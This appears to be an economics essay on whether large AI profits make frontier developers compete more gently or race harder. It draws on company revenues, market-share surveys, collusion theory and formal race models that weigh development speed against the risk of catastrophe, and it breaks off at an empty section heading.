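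The companies' own accounts look stronger than the Ramp data. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 47 percent from the second. Price cuts and discounts reduced the increase by about $600 million, or roughly a tenth. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue rose by almost half to $10 billion. The two companies' revenues are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic includes sales through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales.

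Neither company made an operating profit. Anthropic lost $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. OpenAI's adjusted loss was $10.9 billion, so it spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in. The companies could still keep much of the gain later, because a growing developer pays now for models it hopes to sell in the future. Anthropic's loss included $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations. Without those charges and stock-based pay, it would have made an operating profit of 15 percent of revenue.

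Suppliers get some of the gain that customers don't keep. Anthropic blamed its loss mainly on computing power bought under short-term commitments, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year deals. It has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. When computing power is scarce, its owners can charge more for it, and much of a developer's gain may go to them rather than to profit.

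### Replacing paid work

Optimists about AI profits reply that the right comparison is with wages rather than software sales, because AI could do work that employers now pay people to do. Workers receive roughly half of the world's income, or more than $50 trillion a year. If AI did half of their work at negligible cost, it would save about $25 trillion a year. Developers that kept only Nordhaus's 2.2 percent would make $550 billion in annual profit, about five times the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI at their third-quarter pace. If they kept 20 percent, they would make $5 trillion. Profits could therefore grow enormously even if customers kept nearly all the benefit.

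A few companies already spend roughly a salary's worth on AI per employee. In Kharazian's October figures, the median firm in the top 1 percent spent $10,200 per employee per month, or over $120,000 a year, while the median firm overall spent $16.32 a month. Most of the money went on tools for engineers. But customer support, an obvious place to look for AI replacing paid work, also took a growing share. Of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department, support made up 0.8 percent in June and 13.3 percent in October.

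There is little sign yet that AI mostly works without people. In *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, Kharazian and Stevens (2026) reasoned that agents running by themselves would work through the weekend. Sunday's share of the week's token use fell from 9.8 percent in late 2025 to 6.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, close to its share of ordinary card transactions. The two concluded that employees still start and supervise most AI use. The test is indirect, since an AI that replaced office staff might keep office hours, but the result is hard to reconcile with "software factories" that run around the clock.

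Even if AI replaces a great deal of labor, its developer does not automatically get the wages saved. Suppose an employer pays someone $60,000 a year for work that a model could do at a cost of $600. A company with the only suitable model could charge almost $60,000. If two companies have equally good models and plenty of computing power, the price falls towards $600 and the employer keeps the difference, at least until competition in its own market forces it to pass the saving on. The labor argument is a strong reason to expect a very large total benefit, but the developers' share depends on how far one of them is ahead. A lead becomes more valuable as AI becomes able to replace more wages, but companies with equally good models may still earn very little.

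### Whether growth makes rivals gentler

Abundance might also calm competition through fear of retaliation, which may lead companies that expect to meet in the same market for years to hold back. Economists have mostly studied this with prices, where holding back means not undercutting a rival. Companies that agree to keep prices high usually break the law, but the theory also covers companies that never speak to each other and expect a price cut to start a price war.

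*The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien, Rey and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, explains that companies find it easier to refrain from undercutting each other when they expect their market to grow. A company that undercuts its rival gains today but loses future profits, which are larger in a growing market. *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1986) predicts the reverse for temporary surges in demand. A company can take more business from its rivals during a boom, but they will retaliate later, when demand is back to normal. Companies therefore have to lower their prices during booms to limit the temptation to undercut each other.

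The two results are compatible because one concerns lasting growth and the other a temporary peak. Suppose two companies each earn $5 billion a year while both keep their prices high. Either can undercut the other and collect both companies' profits for one year, after which a permanent price war leaves both with no profit. For simplicity, each company values a dollar of next year's profit at 60 cents today.

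| Market | Extra gain from undercutting now | Value today of the later profits it gives up | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same size | $5 billion | $7.5 billion | Hold back |
| Grows 50 percent every year | $5 billion | $45 billion | Hold back |
| Doubles this year only | $10 billion | $7.5 billion | Undercut |
| Grows 50 percent every year, but a newcomer has an even chance each year of displacing both companies for good | $5 billion | $4.1 billion | Undercut |

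The last row reflects two qualifications from Ivaldi and colleagues. Their result on growth assumes a fixed number of competitors, but growing markets tend to attract new ones. They also find that innovation makes restraint harder, because a company that may soon lose its place to a better product has less future profit to protect.

Ellison (1994) tested the theory of price wars in booms in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*. The committee was a cartel of American railways that in the 1880s set rates for freight, mainly grain, travelling from Chicago to the east coast. Such cartels were legal then, and this one kept weekly records. Cooperation broke down several times, so Ellison could check whether the railways competed harder when demand was high relative to expected future demand. He found little evidence that they did. The records fitted better with Green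 and Porter's (1984) theory that price wars break out because companies can't see what their rivals charge. A railway that lost business could not tell whether demand had dropped or a competitor was giving secret discounts.

The railway evidence weakens the prediction of price wars in booms, but it doesn't confirm that long-term growth brings restraint. It comes from one cartel selling a standard service in a market that rose and fell with the seasons and the harvest, where nobody expected a thousandfold expansion.

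The leading AI companies have cut prices even though the industry has had the kind of growth that should encourage restraint. OpenAI's revenue recovered in the third quarter partly through "aggressive price cuts", according to the Bloomberg report that Dina cites. Lower running costs explain some of the cuts, but the market also closely resembles the case in the last row of the table. The share of Ramp's businesses that paid SpaceXAI rose by 2.2 percentage points in October, to 6.3 percent, and Kharazian expects SpaceXAI to put more price pressure on the two leaders.

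AI companies would probably find it harder to sustain restraint on development speed than on prices. A company can see a rival's list price the day it changes and match it within hours. It may not learn that a rival has rushed a model through testing until the model is on sale, and by then it could need months to catch up.

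## Whether one company is likely to take most of the market

If most of the profit goes to whichever developer is ahead, each company's share depends on how long a lead lasts. Two companies that swap the lead every year each end up with about half of the profit. In a winner-take-most market, a small or early lead grows into a dominant share of sales or profits, and the company that comes second may never get another chance to lead. The prize, meaning the part of the gains that a company loses by coming second, is then close to the total. A company that expects this has little reason to settle for second place, however rich the world becomes.

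*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) examines whether one company could take most of the market for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. Fourteen months later, 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4. But early competition doesn't rule out a later monopoly. Korinek and Vipra point out that many online platforms competed at a loss for years before one or a few of them took over and began to earn monopoly profits.

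### Spreading the cost of training

A developer pays to train a model once, however many people use it. If training costs $10 billion, a company with 100 million customers has to recover $100 from each of them, while a company with 20 million has to recover $500. The bigger company can charge less, or spend five times as much on its next model for the same cost per customer, and either should bring in more customers.

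Rising training costs also limit how many developers can survive. Suppose developers together earn $60 billion a year before training costs. If each spends $10 billion on training, the market can support six of them. If training costs triple every year while earnings only double, it can support four after one year, two after two years and one after three.

Rising training costs stop pushing the market toward monopoly if the market grows as fast as the costs. Korinek and Vipra cited an estimate that spending on computing power for frontier models had roughly tripled every year, and thought it unclear whether costs or expected profits would rise faster. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, since estimated in *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* that businesses were spending $177 billion a year on using generative AI by September 2026, 5.4 times as much as a year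 earlier. Spending isn't profit, and developers may have raised their training budgets faster than the old trend. Still, abundance probably makes monopoly less likely in this respect, because a bigger market can pay for more companies' training runs.

### Learning from users

A developer can also use its customers' conversations to improve its models. A better model attracts more users, who supply more data. *Beyond Private or Public* (2025) presents a formal model in which a small initial difference between two companies can lead to one of them dominating the market if this effect is strong enough.

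Diminishing returns can break the loop. Suppose the first million conversations about tax raise a model's score on tax questions by 20 points, and the next nine million raise it by only 2. A company with ten times as much data as its rival would be only 2 points ahead. Korinek and Vipra cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that learning from data can even favor the company that is behind, if returns fall quickly enough. They add that user data is not the main source of improvement in language models, and that one ChatGPT user gains little when another joins, unlike on a social network.

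### Habit and distribution

Customers may stay with a developer because leaving takes effort. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports a survey of 100 large companies for the venture capital firm a16z. Many OpenAI customers were still using older models, often because they had adopted them early and the models "work well enough". Wang and colleagues concluded that switching costs were rising. But *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* (Kharazian) describes the cost of switching to OpenAI's coding tool as minimal.

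How easily customers can switch AI developers may depend on how they use the technology. A programmer can try a different assistant in an afternoon, while a company that has built its agents (AI programs that carry out tasks in many steps) around one developer's tools may have to rebuild them. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reported an August survey by VentureBeat in which 52 of the 75 businesses using OpenAI's agent platform had made it their main one, compared with 17 of the 45 using Anthropic's. Customers seem aware of the risk of being locked in, since their most common worry about letting a model provider control their agents was losing the flexibility to change models and tools.

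Google has the best distribution of any frontier developer, because it can offer its Gemini models to people who already use its search engine, phones and office software. Yet its share of what businesses spend on API access, which lets their own software use a model directly, fell from 21 to 9 percent in a year, according to Menlo Ventures. Pejic objects that Google sells much of its AI as part of its office and cloud products, which this measure doesn't count. Habit can also help a challenger keep the users it wins. Among new users of Anthropic's claude.ai, six-month retention rose from 25 to 45 percent, according to Rijo (2026), in *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds*.

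### Cheaper money for the leader

Investors pay more for shares in a company that is ahead, so the leader can raise money on better terms. A company worth $1.5 trillion can raise another $100 billion by selling new investors a stake of about 6 percent, while a company worth $500 billion would have to sell about 17 percent. If the leader spends the money on computing power, its next model should be better and its shares worth more. Pejic calls access to capital a major moat and puts the money Anthropic raised around its listing at $107 billion. He expects that if OpenAI listed now, it would be worth less than its last private valuation, raise comparatively little cash and look weak.

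Rivals with another source of money can avoid this problem. Google, for example, can pay for its models out of its other businesses. Elon Musk's xAI had a model in the top three of a widely used leaderboard within 17 months of its founding, which Korinek and Vipra took as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could compete.

### AI that helps to build its successor

AI developers use their own models to write code and do research, so the company with the best internal model should finish the next one sooner. Online platforms had nothing quite like this. Korinek and Vipra warn that this advantage could leave competitors further and further behind, and that a model able to improve itself without human help might lead to a large monopoly.

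Suppose company A is six months ahead of company B, and each takes 12 months to build a new generation of models. A is half a generation ahead. Now suppose each generation speeds up research enough for the next to take 25 percent less time, so that successive generations take 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1, 3.8 and 2.8 months. If B speeds up in the same way as it reaches each generation, it stays six months behind. But by the time A finishes its sixth generation, those six months amount to nearly two generations. Customers choose between the models on sale on the same day, so A can charge for a much larger gap in quality even though its lead in time has not grown.

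The effect disappears if progress gets harder at the same rate. Taking 25 percent less time means working a third faster, so if each generation also requires a third more work than the last, it still takes 12 months and A stays half a generation ahead. A shortage of computing power could have a similar result, because researchers with more ideas would still have to wait to test them.

A also weakens its advantage when it sells its best model, since B's engineers may be able to use it. A could keep the model to itself, but would then give up the revenue from sales. Korinek and Vipra suggest that governments could weaken the loop by making companies share research results and giving outsiders quick access to the best tools.

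There is little evidence on how much using AI to develop the next model matters commercially. Korinek and Vipra point to Google's 2024 statement that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code, but that share doesn't measure how much sooner the next model arrives. If the effect is large, it could make a lead much harder to overturn than scale or habit alone would.

### Paying to keep a rival out

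A leader can also spend money to stop competition before it starts. The economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery explained in 1982 why a monopoly may be willing to outspend any newcomer. Suppose a monopoly earns 100, but if a newcomer gets in, competition lowers prices and the two companies earn 30 each. The monopoly would lose 70, so it will pay up to 70 to keep the newcomer out, for instance by developing and patenting the new technology first. The newcomer would gain 30, so it will pay at most 30 to get in. The monopoly can bid more because competition would reduce the companies' combined earnings from 100 to 60.

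Salant (1982) noted in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* that the argument holds even for an incumbent that is bad at research. In the example, the incumbent could need twice the entrant's budget to make the same discovery and still find it worthwhile. Abundance doesn't remove the incumbent's advantage either, because if every figure is a thousand times larger, the incumbent will pay up to 70,000 and the entrant up to 30,000.

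Outbidding entrants stops being worthwhile when there are enough of them. An incumbent that has to outbid three at 30 each would spend 90 to protect 70. Research is also uncertain, so the company with the biggest budget doesn't always make the discovery. *Uncertain innovation and the persistence of monopoly* (Reinganum, 1984) found that when innovation is uncertain, the incumbent wins less than half the time. One reason is that the incumbent's new product takes sales from its old one. If it earns 100 a year from the old product and would earn 120 from the new one, getting the new one a year earlier is worth only 20. An entrant whose product replaces the old one gains the full 120, so it has a stronger reason to hurry.

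OpenAI was the closest thing to an incumbent in 2023. In October 2024, according to Korinek and Vipra, it insisted that investors in its funding round that month, including the chipmaker Nvidia, agree not to invest in its rivals. About a year later Nvidia agreed to invest in Anthropic.

### What spreads the market

Many businesses buy from more than one developer. Early in 2026, 16 percent of the businesses on Ramp's platform paid both OpenAI and Anthropic, twice as many as a year before, according to Kharazian in *Anthropic's breakout month*. He thought they might be using different models for different jobs, or trying out a second supplier before choosing one. So far they don't seem to be choosing. In October, at least 28.6 percent of businesses must have paid both, because 44.8 percent paid Anthropic and 40.6 percent paid OpenAI, but only 56.8 percent paid for any AI. This could change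 if one model became the best at everything, but *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) found little sign of that. More developers are close together at the frontier, but each keeps its own strengths, and usage is spreading across more of them.

Rivals can also copy the leader through distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. This can be much cheaper than discovering how to produce those answers from scratch. The leader can respond by blocking suspicious accounts or keeping its best model private. Copying shortens a lead, but it is hard to overtake a company by imitating it. Before ChatGPT came out, most AI companies published their methods quite freely, which gave followers an easier way to learn. Korinek and Vipra note that competition has since ended much of this.

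People also carry knowledge between companies when they change jobs. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and newcomers often have to hire from the market leaders and pay extra for it. But this movement of staff can also help the biggest companies, because researchers want to work where there is plenty of computing power. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI, alongside a $650 million licensing deal.

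Open-weight models have taken a lot of work from the leading companies but much less revenue. 岳's *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (2026) reports from Menlo's survey that these models' share of the tokens American businesses use rose from 11 to 19 percent in the year to September 2026, while their share of spending on models fell from 6 to 4 percent. They cost an average of 13 cents per million tokens, compared with about 70 cents for closed models. The gap between usage and spending is wider on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to models from dozens of companies. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that open-weight models handled 78 percent of tokens there by late November, but closed models still accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending.

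Open models may matter because they give customers more choice. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) argues that tools and resources anyone can reuse may make it easier to switch to a competing model later. This benefit depends on developers continuing to give away models that are expensive to train.

New models also arrive quickly, at about 1.8 a day on OpenRouter in 2026. Korinek and Vipra observed that OpenAI has repeatedly released an update shortly after a rival took first place on a leaderboard. 岳 reports that Deedy Das, a partner at Menlo, thinks the difficulty of building frontier models gives the top companies a huge advantage, but that no lead is permanent.

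### Market shares from 2023 to 2026

According to figures in Korinek and Vipra, ChatGPT received 39 percent of all spending on generative AI at the end of 2023. Microsoft's products, which ran on OpenAI's models, received another 30 percent, and Google received 7 percent. Menlo's surveys of businesses cover the period that followed. The earliest figures come from its 2024 report, which Willison (2024) quotes, and those for mid-2025 come from Menlo Ventures (2025).

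| Date | What the figures cover | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Enterprise market | 50% | 12% | – |
| 2024 | Enterprise market | 34% | 24% | – |
| Mid-2025 | Enterprise usage | 25% | 32% | 20% |
| Late 2025 | Enterprise API spending | 27% | 40% | 21% |
| September 2026 | Enterprise API spending | 31% | 55% | 9% |

The rows are hard to compare exactly because the measure changes from usage to spending, and Menlo benefits if Anthropic looks successful. Wang and colleagues, whose firm invests in OpenAI, put OpenAI's share of large companies' spending at about 56 percent in January 2026. Each investor thus found that the company it had backed held just over half the market. Both surveys could be right, since they covered different customers at different times, but relying on either alone would be unwise.

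Ramp's payment records give a second measure. Anthropic's share of the businesses on Ramp's platform rose from less than 1 percent in mid-2023 to 34.4 percent in April 2026, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026). Anthropic first passed OpenAI that month, when OpenAI's share was 32.3 percent, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). It still led in October, but only by about four percentage points. Ramp counts customers regardless of how much they spend, so its measure would miss a lead that comes from a few very large accounts.

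Marshall reports that weekly OpenRouter spending on OpenAI's models overtook spending on Anthropic's in early September. But Anthropic's higher third-quarter revenue suggests it still leads overall.

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal companies score 1,000. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) estimates that the index for language model services fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to about 2,090 three years later, as OpenAI's share dropped from 65 to 34 percent. The paper calls the market moderately concentrated, although the American merger guidelines of 2023 treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

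Menlo's figures for API spending, by contrast, show concentration rising over the most recent year. The shares in the table give an index of about 2,800 in late 2025 and 4,100 in September 2026. The two sources clearly cover different markets, since *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* gives DeepSeek a 13 percent share, while Menlo's numbers imply that it gets less than 1 percent of American businesses' spending on models. The market as a whole may have become less concentrated after 2023, while its most lucrative part may have begun to concentrate again around a new leader.

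OpenAI has kept its lead among consumers, though estimates of how large that lead is vary widely. ChatGPT's market share fell below 50 percent for the first time in June 2026, according to *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026). In October, the web analytics firm Similarweb put its share of web traffic at 56.4 percent, with Gemini and Claude catching up (Qué!, *El mapa de la IA cambia en un año*, 2026). *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives a much higher figure for September, based on web and app use of six chatbots. Web traffic would not include use of ChatGPT's app, which could explain part of the difference.

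### After the first leader

In 2023 OpenAI had the best model, the best-known product and most of the revenue, but within about two years it had lost its lead among businesses. This is good evidence against the idea that the first company to lead the market will keep its lead. It is weaker evidence that no company will, because a later leader may emerge when the market is harder to enter. The models of 2023 could also do little to speed up research, so OpenAI's experience is a poor test of whether a leader can use its models to research faster and stay ahead, which could matter most.

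Losing the lead has not ruined OpenAI either. Menlo estimates that business spending on generative AI grew about a hundredfold between 2023 and September 2026. With that much growth, a company whose share falls from 50 to 31 percent still sells more than 60 times as much as before. The abundance argument relies on outcomes like this, because a developer that expects to do this well in second place has less reason to take desperate risks to stay first.

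But if rivals can overturn a lead, companies have to compete for it again with every generation of models. That resembles the ten separate doublings more than Drexler's single leap, so the temptation to grab returns each time. OpenAI did well after losing the last lead, but that won't much reassure a company that expects AI-assisted research to make the next one permanent.

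## What a larger prize does to the speed of a race

Developers compete for the lead with every generation of models, and each time they must decide how hard to try. In the simplest economic model of such a contest, two risk-neutral rivals spend money they can't recover to win a prize worth V. Each one's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending, so a company that spends $30 million against a rival's $10 million wins three times out of four.

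Each company keeps spending until another dollar adds less than a dollar to its expected winnings. If it spends x and its rival spends y, another dollar raises its chance of winning a prize worth V dollars by about y/(x + y)². When both spend the same amount, that increase is 1/(4x), which adds V/(4x) dollars to expected winnings, so both stop at V/4. Each then has a 50% chance of winning, the same as if both had spent one dollar.

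A larger prize therefore means more racing. Each company spends 25 when the prize is 100 and 250 when it is 1,000.

If the loser receives a fraction s of the prize V and the winner takes the rest, the companies compete only for the difference, (1 − 2s)V, and each spends a quarter of it.

| Total gains (V) | Loser's guaranteed share (s) | Difference between winning and losing | Spending by each company |
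|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 25 |
| 100 | 40% | 20 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 250 |
| 1,000 | 40% | 200 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 45% | 100 | 25 |

Guaranteeing the loser 40 percent of the total cuts spending by four-fifths, but a tenfold increase in the total more than reverses that cut. To keep spending at 25, the loser's share has to rise to 45 percent when the total is 1,000, and to 49.95 percent when it is 100,000. The larger the expected total, the more equal the split has to be to keep the race from speeding up, which is close to the opposite of the abundance argument.

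The result depends on the companies racing by spending money. The cost of spending a dollar doesn't depend on how rich the future will be, so a larger prize justifies spending more. But a developer can also race by testing its models less carefully, which raises the chance of an accident that destroys the gains. Such an accident would destroy a thousand times as much if the gains were a thousand times larger.

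### From patent races to AI races

Economists first modeled research races that posed no danger to anyone. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) trace the early models to Glenn Loury (1979) and to Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz (1980), who studied how market structure affects the intensity and speed of research. In these models, each firm chose once how much to invest. Later economists let firms observe each other's progress, so a firm could overtake the leader or become discouraged after falling behind.

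*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) adds the risk of disaster to the modeling of races. In its model, the value of finishing first can lead AI developers to sacrifice safety. Each developer still makes a single decision and cannot react to what the others do.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. In the model, when the same resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Beyond a critical market size, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda, who works at the public policy school UChicago Harris, told the school (2026)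 that a catastrophe would hurt firms whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

In this model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner but doesn't always make it more dangerous. The effect on risk changes direction at the same critical market size. UChicago Harris reports that extra resources may improve safety when there are few competitors, because each can then do more safety work.

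### The prize and the value a company keeps anyway

Understanding how abundance affects a race requires separating the prize from what a company keeps if it loses. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) separates them in a model where a catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all of them. The race begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A fixed 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. The sooner a company finishes, the better its chance of winning the prize.

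Slowing down gives safety research more time, so in Gan's main case each month of delay makes a catastrophe less likely. Gan measures this as a fall in cumulative hazard, which adds up the danger month by month. A hazard of 1 percent a month for a year, for example, gives a cumulative hazard of 12 percent and a probability of catastrophe of about 11 percent. The "hurdle" is how much cumulative hazard a month of delay has to remove before a racing company will accept it:

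hurdle = Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where π = Π/(Π + NB)

- N is the number of companies, three in the main case.
- r is the monthly discount rate, or what a company loses by getting its money a month later. Gan sets it at 0.25 percent.
- Π is the prize, which only the winner receives.
- B is the value each company has at the end whether or not it wins, as long as there is no catastrophe.
- π is the prize's share of the value of the whole industry. In the main case Π is three times B, so π is one half.
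- κ is the contest's sensitivity to timing. Each month of head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by e^κ. Gan uses 0.075, so a year's head start multiplies the odds by about 2.5.

An example with B at 100 and Π at 300 shows where the formula comes from. Each of the three companies expects 100 plus a third of 300, or 200. Finishing a month earlier raises a company's chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points, which is worth 5, or 2.5 percent of the 200. Receiving everything a month sooner is worth another 0.25 percent. A month of delay therefore reduces what the company expects to receive by 2.75 percent. But a delay by one company removes only a third of the hazard that a delay by all three would remove. The joint delay would have to remove three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent, before any one company would choose to wait.

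Under a rule that binds everyone, waiting doesn't change anyone's position in the race. A month's delay reduces the value of the prize only by the 0.25 percent from discounting, so the companies would accept a delay that removed a thirty-third as much hazard.

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the race | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
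| Speed no longer affects who gets the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule has two causes. Companies compete for the prize, and each company ignores the harm its own speed does to its rivals. How much of the gap the contest for the prize explains depends on the order in which Gan removes the causes, because they multiply each other. Removing the contest closes 91 percent of the gap if Gan does it first, but only 39 percent if Gan corrects the other cause first. The average over the two orders is 65 percent.

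These figures describe a scenario, not a forecast. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan also assumed that racing companies would put half their computing power into research, then chose κ to produce that result. The model therefore can't be evidence that companies will race this fast, but it shows how strong the contest would have to be to make them do so.

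The results also depend on the assumed danger. If racing carries a 25 percent probability of catastrophe instead of 75 percent, the contest's average share of the gap falls to 44 percent. Below about 12 percent, no value of κ would lead companies to choose the assumed research share, because impatience and disregard for their rivals would already push them past it. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 to 10 percent, though the probability should be higher assuming a fast takeoff.

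### Growth that changes nothing

Π and B enter the formula only through π. If abundance multiplies both by a thousand, π stays at one half and the hurdle stays at 8.3 percent. The extra month's lead in the example is then worth 5,000 instead of 5, but the company would also lose 200,000 instead of 200 in a catastrophe.

The next table shows hurdles calculated from Gan's formula, with three companies and the same r and κ. Gan reports only the first of them.

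| What changes | Prize (Π) | Value each company keeps anyway (B) | Hurdle per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 300 | 100 | 8.3% |
| Both grow a thousandfold | 300,000 | 100,000 | 8.3% |
| Only the prize grows a thousandfold | 300,000 | 100 | 15.7% |
| Only the secure value grows tenfold | 300 | 1,000 | 2.1% |
| Only the secure value grows a thousandfold | 300 | 100,000 | 0.8% |

The speed of the race depends on the ratio of the prize (Π) to the amount each company is sure of (B), not on growth itself. Cutting that ratio from 3 to 0.3 lowers the hurdle from 8.3 to about 2.1 percent a month, and this can happen without growth. At the starting point, the industry is worth 600 in total and each company is sure of 100, or 17 percent. If each were sure of 182 instead, or 30 percent of the same total, the prize would shrink to about 55 and the hurdle would fall to the same 2.1 percent.

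Gan runs a similar check. When the prize's share of the industry's value falls from a half to a quarter, with κ unchanged, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 percent. When the share rises instead to three-quarters, companies put as much computing power as they can into research, and the probability rises to 81 percent.

Whether abundance helps therefore depends on which of the two values it increases. If customers keep nearly all the benefit whenever two companies have equally good models, B will hardly grow and most of the extra profit will be added to Π, so the calculation for a prize that grows alone applies. If a company in second place can expect its sales to grow many times over, as OpenAI's did after it lost its lead among businesses, abundance increases B as well.

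The contest could also become more sensitive to timing. If κ is doubled, the companies in Gan's model race as fast as they can and finish in less than 15 months. If it is halved, they take 29 months and the probability of catastrophe falls to 49 percent. A developer that expects AI-assisted research to make an early lead permanent has a high κ, and may race harder even if both the prize and the secure value grow.

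The number of competitors also affects speed. In Gan's model, two companies would take about 28 months, with a 53 percent probability of catastrophe, while four would race at full speed. This broadly agrees with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, although Gan's companies each bring their own computing power instead of dividing a fixed supply. Gan also assumes at first that adding a company doesn't increase the industry's hazard if everyone keeps the same pace. If each new company brings its own hazard, each company may slow down as more join, but the total risk still rises in the cases that Gan calculates.

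### If only one company slows down

The two papers differ more on what one careful company can achieve. UChicago Harris reports that in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a company that convincingly commits to moving slowly gets its competitors to slow down too, which can leave everyone better off. In Gan's main case, if one company cuts its research to 0.06 percent of its computing power, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, and that drop is 27 percent of what a rule for everyone would achieve. For the same reason, Gan does not expect the race to slow under the White House accord of September 2026, which leaves each company free to choose its speed.

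With three companies, Gan finds that rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down themselves only if Π is more than three times B. If Π is smaller than that, they speed up. When one company drops back, the other two are in a closer contest, so a little extra speed raises each one's chance of winning by more. But when the prize is very large, a company whose chance of winning has improved also has more to lose in a catastrophe, and this can outweigh the incentive to speed up. Raising the secure value therefore weakens the race, but it also makes rivals less likely to slow down when one company does.

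Extra safety research has a similar problem, because companies that feel safer respond partly by moving faster. If every company spends 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 percent, the racing companies raise their spending on capability research from 50 to 75 percent. The probability of catastrophe still falls from 75 to 54 percent, but it would fall to 4 percent if a common rule also limited their speed.

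### Why a shared catastrophe may not deter anyone

The companies Gan describes consider the risk to themselves. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even this risk can stop affecting the decision. Tan models two states, each deciding whether to deploy AGI first or let the other do so, but expects the result to hold with more players, including private companies.

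Deploying AGI costs the first player I. With probability p the AGI is safe and creates value V, of which the second player receives a share s. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each player D. The expected payoffs are:

- For the first player: p(1 − s)V − (1 − p)D − I
- For the second player: psV − (1 − p)D

Going first is therefore better by (1 − 2s)pV − I. The cost of catastrophe appears in both payoffs, so it cancels out, which Tan calls the "cancellation effect".

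Suppose an AGI costs 10 to deploy and has an even chance of being safe. If it is safe, it is worth 100, and if it goes wrong, each of two players loses 1,000. If the second player to deploy gets nothing, the first expects to lose 460 and the second expects to lose 500. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, but a player who expects the other to go ahead does better by going first. If the catastrophe were ten times worse, the expected losses would be 4,960 and 5,000, and going first would still be better by 40.

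Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which players deploy at an expected loss. With the same cost and risk, a player would want to go first once the AGI was worth more than 20, but wouldn't expect to come out ahead until it was worth 1,020. The suicide region is the range between those two values, and it widens as the potential catastrophe gets worse.

Sharing the prize restores caution because it reduces the benefit of going first without changing the danger. If the second player receives 40 percent, neither wants to go first until the AGI is worth 100. With equal shares, neither ever does, because the first player bears the deployment cost and gets nothing extra. In Tan's model, a planner who counts both players' losses would wait until the AGI was worth 2,020. To make the players wait that long, the second player's share has to be about 49.5 percent. Tan proposes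 a windfall clause, an advance promise to share very large gains, as one way to provide that share.

The factor (1 − 2s)V also determines spending in the simple contest, so growth in V again weakens any guarantee short of an equal split. At a value of 100,000, a guaranteed share of 40 percent still leaves whoever goes first with an advantage of 9,990. At that value the planner would deploy too, since the expected gain of 50,000 far exceeds the expected losses. In Tan's model, the prospect of abundance does most harm when the AGI is valuable enough to fight over but not yet valuable enough to justify the risk.

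The size of the catastrophe affects the decision again if either of two things changes. A penalty that applies only to the first player, such as a deposit it forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate, makes going first less attractive. Going first becomes more attractive if a player believes its own AGI is safer than its rival's. If it thinks its AGI has a 50 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has 40 percent, the advantage of going first in the example rises from 40 to 140, or to 1,040 if the loss from a catastrophe is 10,000. A player with this belief has a stronger reason to race if it worries more about catastrophe.

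### Companies that can respond to each other

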